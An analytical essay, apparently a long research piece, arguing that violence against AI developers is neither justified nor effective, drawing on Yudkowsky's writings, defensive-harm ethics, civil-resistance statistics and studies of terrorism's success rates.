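The argument that people who warn about AI would attack its developers if they were sincere assumes that attacks would help. Someone who believes in the danger but thinks violence would make it worse will behave peacefully, as these advocates do, so their behaviour is no evidence against their sincerity. The argument also assumes that believers could carry out an effective attack and have no moral objection strong enough to stop them. Yudkowsky says he asks people who make this argument to imagine reading tomorrow that police had arrested him for attacking an AI company's headquarters. He asks whether they would conclude that superintelligence was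 never going to happen, and says they respond with blank stares.

His own analogy is a parent whose child has terminal cancer. However certain the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies will not cure the child. One reader thought this missed how an attacker thinks, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence over AI. The reader suggested a parent who kills cigarette smokers in the hope that his daughter's cancer will not return. This comparison is better because smoking causes cancer, which makes the idea feel less absurd, but the killings still would not protect the child.

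After 1945, many people believed that if every country acquired nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them, and that their own families might die. Yudkowsky notes that they did not attack the owners of uranium mines to show how worried they were. Nobody now concludes from this that they were only pretending to be afraid. Attacks would not have removed countries' reasons for wanting the bomb. The people who feared nuclear war instead built a coalition and then an international system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility.

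The nuclear example is weaker as a reason to expect a treaty on AI. Readers pointed out that governments cooperated only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that AI could be profitable in a way that nuclear weapons never were. But even if a treaty is unlikely, violence would not produce one.

Some people may look for violence as proof of commitment, whatever it achieves. They expect anyone who predicts the end of the world to make an extreme sacrifice, and an ordinary political campaign looks too comfortable to them. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that such sceptics see violence as a form of personal expression, as though expressing extreme feelings in an extreme way would make the world give in. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the man who attacked Altman's home might have meant it as a sign of conviction, and another replied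 that, according to the criminal complaint, he had said so himself. But an attacker does not decide how others interpret the attack, and the first reader noted that the public could just as well take it as a sign that the attacker, and everyone who shares his fear, is violently insane.

A more careful critic can argue that the belief justifies violence whether or not the people who hold it are sincere or act on it. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* applies this argument to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. "The larger the harm, the more extreme the justified response," it argues, so even a modest chance of extinction could justify terrible acts once petitions and elections have failed. It adds that none of the leading advocates has answered this argument.

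A utilitarian would judge an attack by how much it changes the chance of extinction, multiplied by the number of lives at stake. If an attack raises that chance by one in a million, then with about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. Raising the stakes makes that loss larger and can't turn it into a gain. The failure of petitions can't either, because an attack that would not have worked before they failed will not work afterwards. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he writes that being desperate doesn't change how violence works.

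A belief can move people to violence without justifying it. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* argues that fear of the end times can drive people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and gives the Unabomber as an example. He justified nearly 20 years of bombings by claiming that modern technology had to be destroyed before it ended in disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares cite him as evidence that such violence fails, since he did not reverse industrialisation. Both points are correct. The argument that violence fails can show a potential attacker that his plan is a mistake, but only if he is still willing to listen to reason.

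Dossier's question exposes a limit of the practical argument. If good evidence showed that an attack would reduce the risk of extinction, anyone who had rejected violence only because it doesn't work would no longer have a reason to reject it. Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to follow moral rules instead of such calculations would still apply.

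## Lawful force, unlawful force and the ethics of defence

Most people who reject violence against AI developers accept some uses of force. They expect the police to stop a burglar, and Yudkowsky wants states to enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Anyone who supports enforcing such a ban but rejects private violence has to explain why a government may threaten a developer with force and a private citizen may not.

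### Force that people can predict

Yudkowsky argues that people can predict lawful force and avoid it by obeying known rules. They can't predict or avoid private attacks this way, because anyone could become an attacker and each attacker would have their own idea of what deserves punishment.

Ron Gibson could not have known from any law in Indianapolis that backing a data centre could lead to gunfire at his door. Yudkowsky had used a similar example in 2023, writing that he thought restrictive zoning rules were wrong but did not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforced them.

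Predictable force can still be unjust. Yudkowsky mentions a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest. The peasant knows how to avoid punishment, but the law still robs him. So predictability doesn't make lawful force right. But private violence also harms people it never touches, because they can no longer tell what is safe to do.

The idea resembles the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state, in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Others may use force only where the state allows it, as in self-defence. By "legitimate" Weber meant that people accept the state's claim, whether from custom, devotion to a leader or belief in legal rules, not that they are right to accept it. A popular tyrant whose police arrest people on a whim could satisfy Weber's definition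 but would fail Yudkowsky's test.

Yudkowsky's test is closer to what lawyers call the rule of law. *The Rule of Law*, from the British think tank Policy Exchange, summarises a tradition running from Thomas Aquinas to the modern legal philosophers Lon Fuller and John Finnis. They argued that legal rules must be prospective, clear, general and possible to obey, and that officials must uphold them in practice. Otherwise, people can't reliably avoid punishment. A law that punishes people for what they did last year, for example, gives them no chance to comply.

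### The TIME article

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article for TIME, proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI, with no exemption for governments or armies. States would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power used to train any one system, lowering the cap as training methods improved.

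If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, Yudkowsky wanted its members to be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at "some risk of nuclear exchange". He also wrote that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear war.

Some reports changed what he had said. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted the airstrike sentence accurately, but its headline, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*, which survives in a Lifeboat Foundation repost, left out the treaty and the condition that a country had defied it. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* claimed that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI. He had proposed conventional strikes and accepted that the other side might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vice's headline was fairer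 than that claim, because he had ranked nuclear war as the lesser of the two disasters.

Yudkowsky calls the phrase "nuking datacenters" a fabrication. A reader of his 2026 essay pointed to an off-the-cuff remark from before the TIME article, in which he imagined the United States and China signing a treaty that involved using nuclear weapons. Another reader shared Yudkowsky's later response, in which he said he had forgotten the remark, withdrew it and apologised.

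Mike Solana, who writes the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, quoted the disputed sentences accurately in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* and still thought that Yudkowsky had moved the debate towards violence. He argued that extinction was speculation, whereas the only violence anyone had proposed was Yudkowsky's. Solana did not expect Yudkowsky to arm himself, but wrote "You're going to get someone killed" because he feared that unstable people were looking for a reason to act.

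In ordinary English, though, a "call for violence" usually means urging people to attack someone. The article proposed that governments adopt a rule and enforce it if a country broke it. If that counts as a call for violence, so does a proposal for a new tax, and the phrase no longer distinguishes a legislator from someone who urges a firebombing. Solana's fear about unstable readers could be correct even if his description of the article is wrong.

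A better objection is that the airstrike might not be lawful. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky concedes that a strike on a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary, and cites Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. But the UN Security Council unanimously condemned that raid as a violation of the UN Charter. In a forum discussion of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, one commenter thought Israel had been right to attack but called Yudkowsky's plan "an unprecedented sanctioning of force". The commenter noted that no treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons committed its members to bombing suspected reactors. Another critic imagined foreign aircraft bombing Uganda for training an AI to cure a local disease, under a treaty Uganda had never signed. Such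 a strike could meet Yudkowsky's test of being predictable and avoidable and still break international law.

The strike might also start a war. Vice argued that neither China nor the United States would tolerate an attack on a data centre on its own soil. Another critic imagined China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI. He put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%, and expected it to hide its data centres and speed up its research instead.

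Yudkowsky replies that many wars begin because one government misjudges what another will fight over, so countries should state their limits plainly in advance. He cites a view that Hitler misread Britain's polite warnings about Poland because he did not let professional diplomats explain them. A reader objected that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who persuaded him that the British were bluffing. If the reader is right, stating limits plainly isn't enough, because the other side also has to believe the warning.

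Whether the ban is worth the risk of war depends mainly on how likely extinction is. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, and count only people alive today. A ban that lowers the chance of extinction by *d* then saves more lives than it takes, on average, as long as it raises the chance of war by less than 2*d*. Someone who thinks the ban would remove a 1% chance of extinction should accept an increase of less than two percentage points in the chance of war, while someone who thinks it would remove a 30% chance could accept almost 60. People who agree on what Yudkowsky proposed can therefore still disagree about whether it is sensible or monstrous.

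### When defensive harm is justified

A private attacker can't appeal to any treaty, but he may claim to be defending other people, as a passer-by does who stops a gunman. Philosophers have developed conditions for harming someone in defence. Two influential accounts are Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) and Helen Frowe's *Defensive Killing* (2014). They differ on details, but the usual conditions are these:

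- **Liability:** the target has lost the usual right against such harm, through responsibility for a wrongful threat.
- **Necessity:** no less harmful act would avert the threat.
- **Proportionality:** the harm is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents.
- **Prospect of success:** the act has a reasonable chance of averting the threat.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is real and serious. An attack on an AI developer would still fail these conditions.

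The attacker's best argument is about liability to defensive harm. McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. He thinks the driver is liable because she chose to drive, knowing that it carries a small risk to others. Frowe accepts that even civilians who contribute indirectly to an unjust war can be liable. On views like these, a developer's good intentions might not fully exempt them from liability.

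But the driver's car is about to hit someone, and stopping it saves that person. A developer's work becomes deadly only through many later decisions by other people, who would probably make the same decisions without him. If such a remote contribution were enough for liability, it would be hard to exclude investors, workers in chip factories or the half of American adults who use chatbots. McMahan also holds that people are not liable to be harmed if harming them would do nothing to avert the threat. So the evidence that attacks don't work matters to the developer's rights as well as to the attacker's strategy. No plausible theory makes Gibson's eight-year-old son or Altman's small child liable.

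Defensive force must be necessary, and attacks on AI developers are not, because people who fear AI can still campaign, vote and sue, and most of the public already wants more regulation. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked what should happen if the law refuses to act, given how much money technology companies can spend on politics. That is a serious worry, but even if legislation is blocked, an attack that would not prevent the harm is still unnecessary. Criminal law also generally allows deadly force in defence only against an imminent danger. When the danger is not imminent, other people still have time to intervene, and the prediction of harm may turn out to be wrong.

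Proportionality compares the harm an attack prevents with the harm it does, including any injuries to relatives, guards and neighbours. Dossier assumes that this condition is easy to satisfy because extinction is so bad, but an attack that prevents nothing is disproportionate whatever the stakes.

Philosophers disagree about whether defence always needs a reasonable prospect of success. Daniel Statman pointed out in a 2008 article that hardly anyone condemns the Jews who fought in the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943, although they had almost no chance of defeating the Germans. He suggested that victims who resist with no hope of winning are defending their honour. The ghetto fighters were resisting soldiers who had come to deport them to their deaths, and they had no peaceful way out. An attacker who expects AI to kill everyone might compare himself with them, but he still has peaceful options, and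 attacking a developer at home harms the cause of the people he claims to defend.

An attacker must also explain what gives him authority to act for the people he claims to defend. A passer-by needs no mandate to rescue a drowning child, who plainly wants help. But people disagree about whether humanity is in danger, and very few want anyone to firebomb houses on their behalf. Christopher Finlay defends armed resistance to severe oppression in *Terrorism and the Right to Resist* (2015), but he also asks whether those who fight in a people's name can legitimately claim to represent it. Cécile Fabre rejects the traditional view that only a legitimate authority may wage war. Even if she is right, an attacker would still have to meet the other conditions.

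The need for authority is clearest when sincere people reach opposite conclusions. One reader of the TIME article observed that somebody who expects AI to cure ageing might regard a 30-year ban as the mass killing of 1.9 to 3.8 billion people. If private conviction were enough to justify violence, that person could attack Yudkowsky for the same reason someone else attacks Altman.

### The objection from revolutions

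Zvi condemns political violence without exception, but many people make exceptions for historical cases. A reader used one such case in the strongest reply to Yudkowsky's 2026 essay. The reader accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence, but denied that states always punish predictably or that private groups are always vigilantes. In the English Civil War, the reader argued, Parliament's force was legitimate because Parliament upheld rules that Charles I was breaking, not because of its official standing. Some states also use force capriciously to avoid being held to account. Even in ordinary states, prosecutors have wide discretion over whom to charge.

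The history supports part of this, because the English did not agree on who held lawful authority. *Malcolm on the English Revolution Part 1* lists rival claims to sovereignty made for the king alone, the king in Parliament, both houses together, the Commons alone, the law and the people. When Charles's opponents put him on trial in 1649, he replied that no earthly power could judge him, and no established procedure existed for doing so. A list of official bodies would not have settled which side was using lawful force.

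Parliament did not always follow the rules either. *Parliament, Crown and the Rule of Law in Britain* notes that Parliament passed acts of attainder, which condemned people without an ordinary trial. It used one against the Earl of Strafford, the king's minister, in 1641, after prosecutors had struggled to convict him. Seven years later the army expelled the members who opposed putting Charles on trial. Parliament may still have had the better cause, but people could not reliably predict how it would use force.

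Parliament was nevertheless very different from a person acting alone, such as the man accused of attacking Altman's home, who represented no assembly. Parliament had sat for centuries, claimed public authority, raised taxes and commanded an army that could obey an order to stop. The American colonists also acted through assemblies and a Continental Congress, which published their grievances and later negotiated peace. One reader described their war as the defence of a government they had already declared, although fighting began more than a year before the Declaration of Independence.

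Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had limited his claim to states with working police, which would exclude early modern England and the Russia of 1917. That overstates the limit, because Yudkowsky wrote that nonviolent movements succeed more often "especially" in such states, which is a claim about results. But he also described predictable force as a feature of a well-functioning society and said that not all countries have it, so his distinction leaves room for resistance to a lawless state. The United States in 2026 has serious faults, but opponents of data centres can still win votes in its legislatures.

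The abolitionist John Brown is a harder case, and Yudkowsky admits that one can defend him. In 1859 Brown led about 20 men in a raid on the federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start a revolt against slavery. Even he sought some form of public authority, holding a convention the year before that adopted a provisional constitution and made him commander-in-chief. He was also opposing a harm already happening to millions of people, who could not vote or sue for their freedom. The danger from superintelligence, by contrast, is a disputed prediction, and the people who fear it have full political rights.

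An attacker also asks the public to trust him far more than a government does. The advocate who phoned AI companies in November 2025 to warn them about Stop AI's co-founder later wrote that people join movements voluntarily and that nobody can entirely control where a movement goes. The advocate thought it hard to imagine a more legitimate use of state force than saving everyone's life, but argued that private attacks would backfire, for example by helping critics discredit the movement and giving governments a reason to suppress dissent. Even if an attacker sincerely promised to harm only the heads of AI companies, engineers and their families would have no reason to rely on that promise, because they can't vote him out or appeal against his decisions.

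## Armed and nonviolent campaigns compared

Stop AI's 3.5% target comes from research that Erica Chenoweth began with fellow political scientist Maria Stephan. Yudkowsky probably had the same research in mind when he wrote that statistics favour nonviolent movements. Critics have shown that the research's main finding, that peaceful campaigns succeed twice as often as armed ones, is less secure than activists assume.

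### What counted as a campaign

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, lists 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. To be listed, a movement had to act openly and repeatedly towards a political goal. It could last for days or years, but it needed recognisable leaders, which excluded riots and spontaneous crowds. Nearly all aimed to overthrow a government, expel a foreign occupier or break away from a state. The list leaves out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement.

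The nonviolent and armed cases came from different sources. The nonviolent campaigns were drawn from the scholarly literature and checked against other sources, and experts were asked what was missing. Most of the armed campaigns came from the Correlates of War project, a database that includes a conflict only if at least 1,000 people died in battle. Many movements used both methods, so classifying them required a judgement about which one dominated. A campaign counted as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence.

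A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. One that won significant concessions, such as limited autonomy, but fell short of that standard was a "limited success". All other campaigns, including those still going on in 2006, counted as failures.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended. It counted a campaign as a success only if it succeeded within a year of its peak. The table shows the share of campaigns that succeeded outright.

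| Period | Nonviolent | Armed |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% |

Over the whole period to 2019, 61% of armed campaigns and 33% of nonviolent ones failed completely. About a quarter of armed campaigns achieved their goals.

### Participation and defection

Chenoweth and Stephan turned the article into a prize-winning book with the same title (2011), in which they explain the difference mainly by the number of people who take part. Joining a strike or boycott takes less physical strength than joining a guerrilla army and raises fewer moral doubts, so a nonviolent campaign can recruit old people, parents and people who would never kill anyone. A larger and more varied movement disrupts more of the economy. It is also more likely to include friends and relatives of the soldiers, officials and business owners the government depends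 on, some of whom may then stop cooperating with it. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators.

"Why Civil Resistance Works" also argues that repression is more likely to backfire against a government when its victims are unarmed. Its example is East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975. Guerrillas fought back, but by 1980 Indonesia had destroyed most of the armed resistance, and nearly a third of the population had died. From 1988 a network of young activists organised peaceful protests. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. A British film-maker recorded the shooting, and the film caused outrage abroad. The next year the United States Congress cut funding for training Indonesia's military. After the dictator, Suharto, fell in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum, and almost 80%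 of voters chose independence.

East Timor is a useful case because people with the same cause tried both armed and nonviolent resistance. But the fall of Suharto also changed their chances, and armed guerrillas stayed in the mountains throughout, although their leader told them not to fight during the violence that followed the independence vote.

The statistics support some parts of this explanation better than others. When governments responded with violence, the odds of full success rather than failure were more than six times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for armed ones. Campaigns were also more likely to succeed when security forces defected in large numbers. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent methods to make such defections more likely, but the effect they found was not statistically significant. They suggest that their measure was too strict because it missed civil servants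 and other civilians who changed sides. They also recorded each campaign only in its peak year, so the data can't show whether security forces defected before the government began to fall or because it was already falling.

### The decline since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than 40% of the time from the 1960s until about 2010, with a peak of 65% in the 1990s. Since then they have become more common but less successful. Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements themselves. In the 1990s the average campaign had 2.7% of the population taking part at its peak, but since 2010 the average has been only 1.3%. Movements have also come to rely on marches, which are easier to arrange than general strikes but put less pressure on a government. Social media lets organisers gather a large crowd before they have built an organisation that can plan or negotiate.

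Governments have adapted too. In an interview with Lau (2021) in *Histories of Violence*, Chenoweth said that many now single out particular activists instead of attacking crowds, which would cause more outrage.

Changes in protest movements can't explain why armed campaigns also did worse, with their success rate falling to 8%. Governments may have become harder to defeat by any method, or armed groups may have declined for a separate reason, since the United States and the Soviet Union stopped financing so many of them when the Cold War ended. The old 53% success rate for nonviolent campaigns is too optimistic for a movement starting today. The decline doesn't strengthen the case for violence either, because nonviolent campaigns went from being about twice as likely to succeed as armed ones to four times as likely.

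### The 3.5% rule

The 3.5% rule is the claim that no government has withstood a challenge from 3.5% of its population during a peak event, such as a mass protest on one day. It became popular in the United States in 2025, as activists organised against President Trump. One organiser called it "kind of a golden rule" in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). According to Convergence, a left-wing American magazine, nearly 2% of the country joined the first "No Kings" protests that year. Reaching 3.5% would take about 12 million people.

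Chenoweth, who discovered the 3.5% pattern, calls it a tendency rather than a law in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024). An uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part. Most of the nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5%, so the rule rests on the minority that did. The figure describes past movements, and Chenoweth warns that aiming for it without building wider public support doesn't guarantee success.

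People who march are usually a small part of a movement's support. Chenoweth, quoted by the Commons Social Change Library, calls large-scale participation "the tip of the iceberg". If broad support produces both the crowd and the victory, getting existing supporters to march on one day may add little to a movement's chance of winning. The problem for AI safety advocates is turnout, because two-thirds of Americans already want more regulation of AI but few of them march for it.

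The rule also concerns whether governments survive, and many activists have other goals. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* criticises how Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that wanted new policies, used the figure. Stop AI's use of it has the same weakness.

### Violent flanks

Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, or its violent flank if it uses violence. About 40% of the campaigns that Chenoweth counts as nonviolent had a violent flank. Nearly everyone who campaigns against AI is peaceful and the possible harm comes from a violent few, so the effect of violent flanks is more relevant to AI than the comparison between peaceful and armed campaigns.

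Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns in a 2015 article, *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* They found no general benefit from a simultaneous armed struggle. Campaigns with an armed struggle alongside them attracted fewer participants, and smaller campaigns were less likely to win, so the armed groups seem to have harmed these campaigns indirectly by reducing participation.

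Eight years later, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2023) reviewed the accumulated research. On balance, organised armed violence appeared to lower an otherwise nonviolent movement's chances of success. Unarmed collective violence, such as rioting, had more ambiguous effects. Chenoweth thought researchers needed to be more precise about the scale and intensity of the violence they were comparing, and about how the media presented it. This precision matters because a few broken windows and a week of arson could both count as a violent flank.

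Some researchers disagree about how armed flanks affect nonviolent campaigns. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch argued in *Better the Devil You Know?* (2019) that terrorism by a fringe group can give moderate nonviolent campaigners an advantage, because a government that faces both may choose to deal with the moderates. This works only if the government believes that satisfying the moderates would reduce the violence. PauseAI could not offer that reduction, because it has no influence over a stranger acting alone.

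It is also hard to tell how far violence causes movements to fail and how far it results from their failure. Since 2010, more than half of nonviolent movements have had violent flanks, up from about a third, while success rates have fallen. Chenoweth thinks violence contributed to the decline by giving governments an excuse for crackdowns that also hit peaceful participants. But governments also send infiltrators to provoke violence, and people may turn to it because their peaceful campaign is already losing. Chenoweth told Lau that fringe violence may attract attention in the short term but very rarely brings long-term success.

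### Missing and misclassified campaigns

The most serious statistical problem is that researchers can't count campaigns they have never heard of. Failed armed rebellions leave evidence of battles and deaths, but a peaceful movement that the police break up in its second week may leave nothing that a historian abroad would notice. If the data omit many such failures, they overstate the success rate of nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth called this the major limitation of their study and asked experts to look for missing failures.

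Fabrice Lehoucq, a political scientist, found 13 South American campaigns that he thought were missing from the list. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded, a rate of 27%, which is about the same as for armed campaigns. Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria.

In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) tested how much such gaps could matter. He first repeated the eight main statistical analyses in Chenoweth and Stephan's book and got the same numbers. In three of the eight, however, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. The book had marked those results as significant because nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when taken together. Dworschak then chose the most demanding analysis in which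 nonviolence still had a significant effect. He added simulated nonviolent failures, modelled on real ones, to the 134 campaigns it covered. On average, one added failure was enough to make the result insignificant.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the result Dworschak chose was barely significant to begin with and compared campaigns of equal size. If nonviolence works by attracting more people, that comparison removes much of the effect it is supposed to measure. When he stopped adjusting for size, the advantage of nonviolence grew and could withstand more failed campaigns missing from the data, although other differences between the campaigns could still explain it.

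Losing statistical significance is also very different from showing that violence works better. Take the success rates to 2019, 51% and 26%, and suppose that researchers found every armed campaign but missed some nonviolent failures. If they recorded *N* nonviolent campaigns and missed *x* failures, the true success rate was

0.51 × *N* / (*N* + *x*).

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns falls to 26%, the rate for armed campaigns, only if researchers missed about 96 failed nonviolent campaigns for every 100 nonviolent campaigns they recorded. That is possible, since nobody knows how many small movements vanished, but if researchers missed fewer, nonviolent campaigns still succeeded more often. Dworschak says that his results do not show violence to be more effective, and that at most they may suggest no difference between the two.

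Alexei Anisin, another critic, objected to the two categories and, in a 2020 article, replaced them with four: nonviolent, unarmed violent, reactive violent (violence in response to state violence) and fully violent. He also added nineteenth-century campaigns. By his count, purely nonviolent campaigns did worse than Chenoweth and Stephan had claimed, and campaigns with unarmed or reactive violence did better.

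Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, agree that dividing campaigns into two categories is crude but doubt that Anisin's categories are better. He classified Madagascar's campaign of 1991–93 as unarmed violence, although news reports mentioned stone-throwing in only 2% of 147 events. He also relied on his own judgement, whereas Chenoweth and Stephan had consulted outside experts. Onken and colleagues add that rebels in the nineteenth century did not face machine guns or aircraft, so their victories are weak evidence of how an uprising would fare today.

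Anisin also counts Molotov cocktails as unarmed violence, which Onken and colleagues find questionable. By his definition, throwing the bottle at Altman's gate would be "unarmed" violence. His results are not evidence about that attack, because he classified whole movements in which some people threw such things, and the attack was not part of any movement's campaign.

Even if violence appears in many successful movements, it may not have helped them. Large movements are more likely to win, but they are also more likely to include someone who turns violent and to have that violence reported. The sociologist William Gamson, looking back on his own study of American protest groups, concluded that violence was "more a symptom of success than a cause".

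### Riots and ordinary protest

Benjamin Case argues that riots can strengthen peaceful protest. He found in annual US data that years with more riots also had more nonviolent protests. He reports that some rioters feel liberated by breaking shop windows, a feeling that might keep them involved.

The pattern in Case's data is real, but shocking events such as police killings could also explain it. They can bring both rioters and peaceful marchers onto the streets, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. *Responses to critiques of nonviolence* (2022) raises a different objection, drawn from Gene Sharp, the American scholar who catalogued 198 methods of nonviolent action. Sharp reserved the term for acts that go beyond what the authorities normally accept. A march by Black Americans in the South in the 1950s met that test, but a march with a police permit in an American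 city today usually doesn't. Case may therefore have compared disruptive protest with routine protest and left out strikes and blockades, which can be both disruptive and peaceful.

The same article points out that strikers and even soldiers report a similar feeling of liberation. It also mentions that riots harm other people, more than 50 of whom died in the 1992 Los Angeles riot.

### Popular causes and renamed violence

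Nonviolent movements might win more often because they take on conflicts that are easier to win. Chenoweth replies that they still do better after adjusting for the type of government, its military strength and its use of repression. But these adjustments don't account for how popular the cause was before the movement chose its method. Dahl, Gates, Gleditsch and González argued in 2021 that movements that can attract many people have good reason to choose nonviolent methods, while those with few supporters may take up arms because armed struggle needs fewer people.

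Popularity could in principle explain the whole difference in success rates. Suppose that popular movements win 60% of the time and unpopular ones 20%, whatever methods they use. If 80% of the nonviolent campaigns and 15% of the armed ones are popular, the nonviolent campaigns will win 52% of the time and the armed ones 26%, almost exactly what Chenoweth and Stephan found. These inputs are invented, and the true explanation is probably a mixture of popularity and methods. But the example shows why an unpopular group can't assume that giving up violence would double its chances. The example doesn't support attacks either, because it assumes that violence never improves anyone's chances.

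In ordinary speech, people call defeated rebels terrorists and victorious ones founding fathers, which some critics say gives violence a worse reputation than it deserves. This does not explain the 26% success rate of armed campaigns, because Chenoweth and Stephan counted armed victories as violent successes. They include Algeria's war of independence from France, for example. That war killed hundreds of thousands of people in a population of about nine million, and Onken and colleagues object that a simple count of successes ignores such losses.

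The complaint is stronger for movements that used both methods. People remember the Philippine revolution of 1986 as peaceful, although some participants had homemade grenades. Anisin also thinks that the list leaves out many successful violent revolutions. If he is right, the armed success rate is too low, and correcting it would shift the comparison further towards armed campaigns, on top of the correction for missing peaceful failures.

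### What the research covers

All these studies compare organised movements, nearly all of which wanted to topple a government or win territory. They do not measure what happens when one person attacks a private company or its chief executive. Stephan and Chenoweth's definition of a campaign excludes such an attack, which has no leadership and no continuing series of tactics. The 26% success rate for armed campaigns therefore does not estimate a lone attacker's chances. Most of those campaigns had fighters and commanders, and some had support from foreign states. Research on terrorist groups and assassins is more relevant to lone attacks.

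The studies also do not measure campaigns for regulation in a democracy, so neither PauseAI nor Stop AI can use the 51% figure as a forecast. Chenoweth notes that thousands of campaigns since 1900 have had other goals, such as labour rights, environmental justice and corporate accountability, and left them out because comparable figures are harder to find. Stephan and Chenoweth also distinguish nonviolent resistance from lobbying, elections and lawmaking, so PauseAI's appeals to politicians would not count. Its marches might, because Stephan and Chenoweth include symbolic protests among nonviolent methods, although Sharp's stricter test would exclude most lawful marches in a democracy. Stop AI's blockades fit both definitions better, but their immediate target is a company.

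The mechanism Stephan and Chenoweth propose may apply more widely than their success rates. A government depends on soldiers and officials who obey it, and an AI company depends on engineers, investors and customers. A peaceful movement can try to persuade those people to withdraw their help. They have less reason to listen to a movement they associate with firebombs, just as Stephan and Chenoweth expected soldiers to unite against armed rebels. This is an analogy, however, and it relies on their claim about defections, for which their statistical evidence was weakest.

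## What terrorism and assassination have achieved

Terrorist groups seldom achieve their stated aims, though their attacks have sometimes won smaller concessions. Killing a dictator can change a country's institutions, but researchers have found no similar effect in democracies. Most of this evidence concerns groups or heads of state. A group's violence is persuasive mainly because the group can stop it, and a person acting alone against AI developers lacks that ability.

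### How often terrorist groups get what they want

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) studied 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. He identified 42 aims from the groups' own statements and checked whether each had been achieved. The groups had achieved three, or 7%, and the rate rises to 17% if limited successes count. Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia, drove foreign peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli troops in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka. Economic sanctions, which few people consider powerful, had worked 34% of the time in the leading study of them.

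Abrahms scored the groups generously. He counted partial successes, gave terrorism the credit even where a peace process may have helped, and ignored any setbacks the attacks provoked. But his choice of groups may have made terrorism look less effective than it is. All 28 were still active after 2001, so the sample excluded any group that had won and disbanded earlier.

All three successes belonged to groups that mostly attacked soldiers, police and diplomats. Groups that mostly attacked civilians had 28 of the 42 aims and achieved none. Abrahms thinks people infer attackers' aims from the effects of the attack. When a bomb kills people in their homes, the public concludes that the bombers want to destroy its society, whatever they demand, and the government sees no point in bargaining. He traces this reaction in Russia after the apartment bombings of 1999, in the United States after 11 September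 2001, and in Israel during the first Palestinian uprising.

The 2006 figures only weakly support the point about targets. Only two of the 28 groups succeeded, and both were among the nine that mostly attacked military targets. If targets made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in ten. Abrahms (2012) therefore repeated the test on 125 violent campaigns, and again found that attacks on civilians were significantly less effective. In *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015), he wrote that hardly any of the thousands of groups since about 1970 had won their demands that way.

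Abrahms counts businesses as civilian targets, so attacks on AI companies would fall into the less successful category. An attack on a chief executive might still give the public a clearer idea of the attacker's aim than a bomb on a train does.

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), published by the American research organisation RAND, examined 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. By 2006, 244 were still active and 136 had splintered, with their members fighting on in other groups. Of the remaining 268, 43% ended because they turned to politics, 40% because police arrested or killed key members, and 7% because of military force. The other 10% won. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely did. Nearly two-thirds of all the groups had fewer than 100 members.

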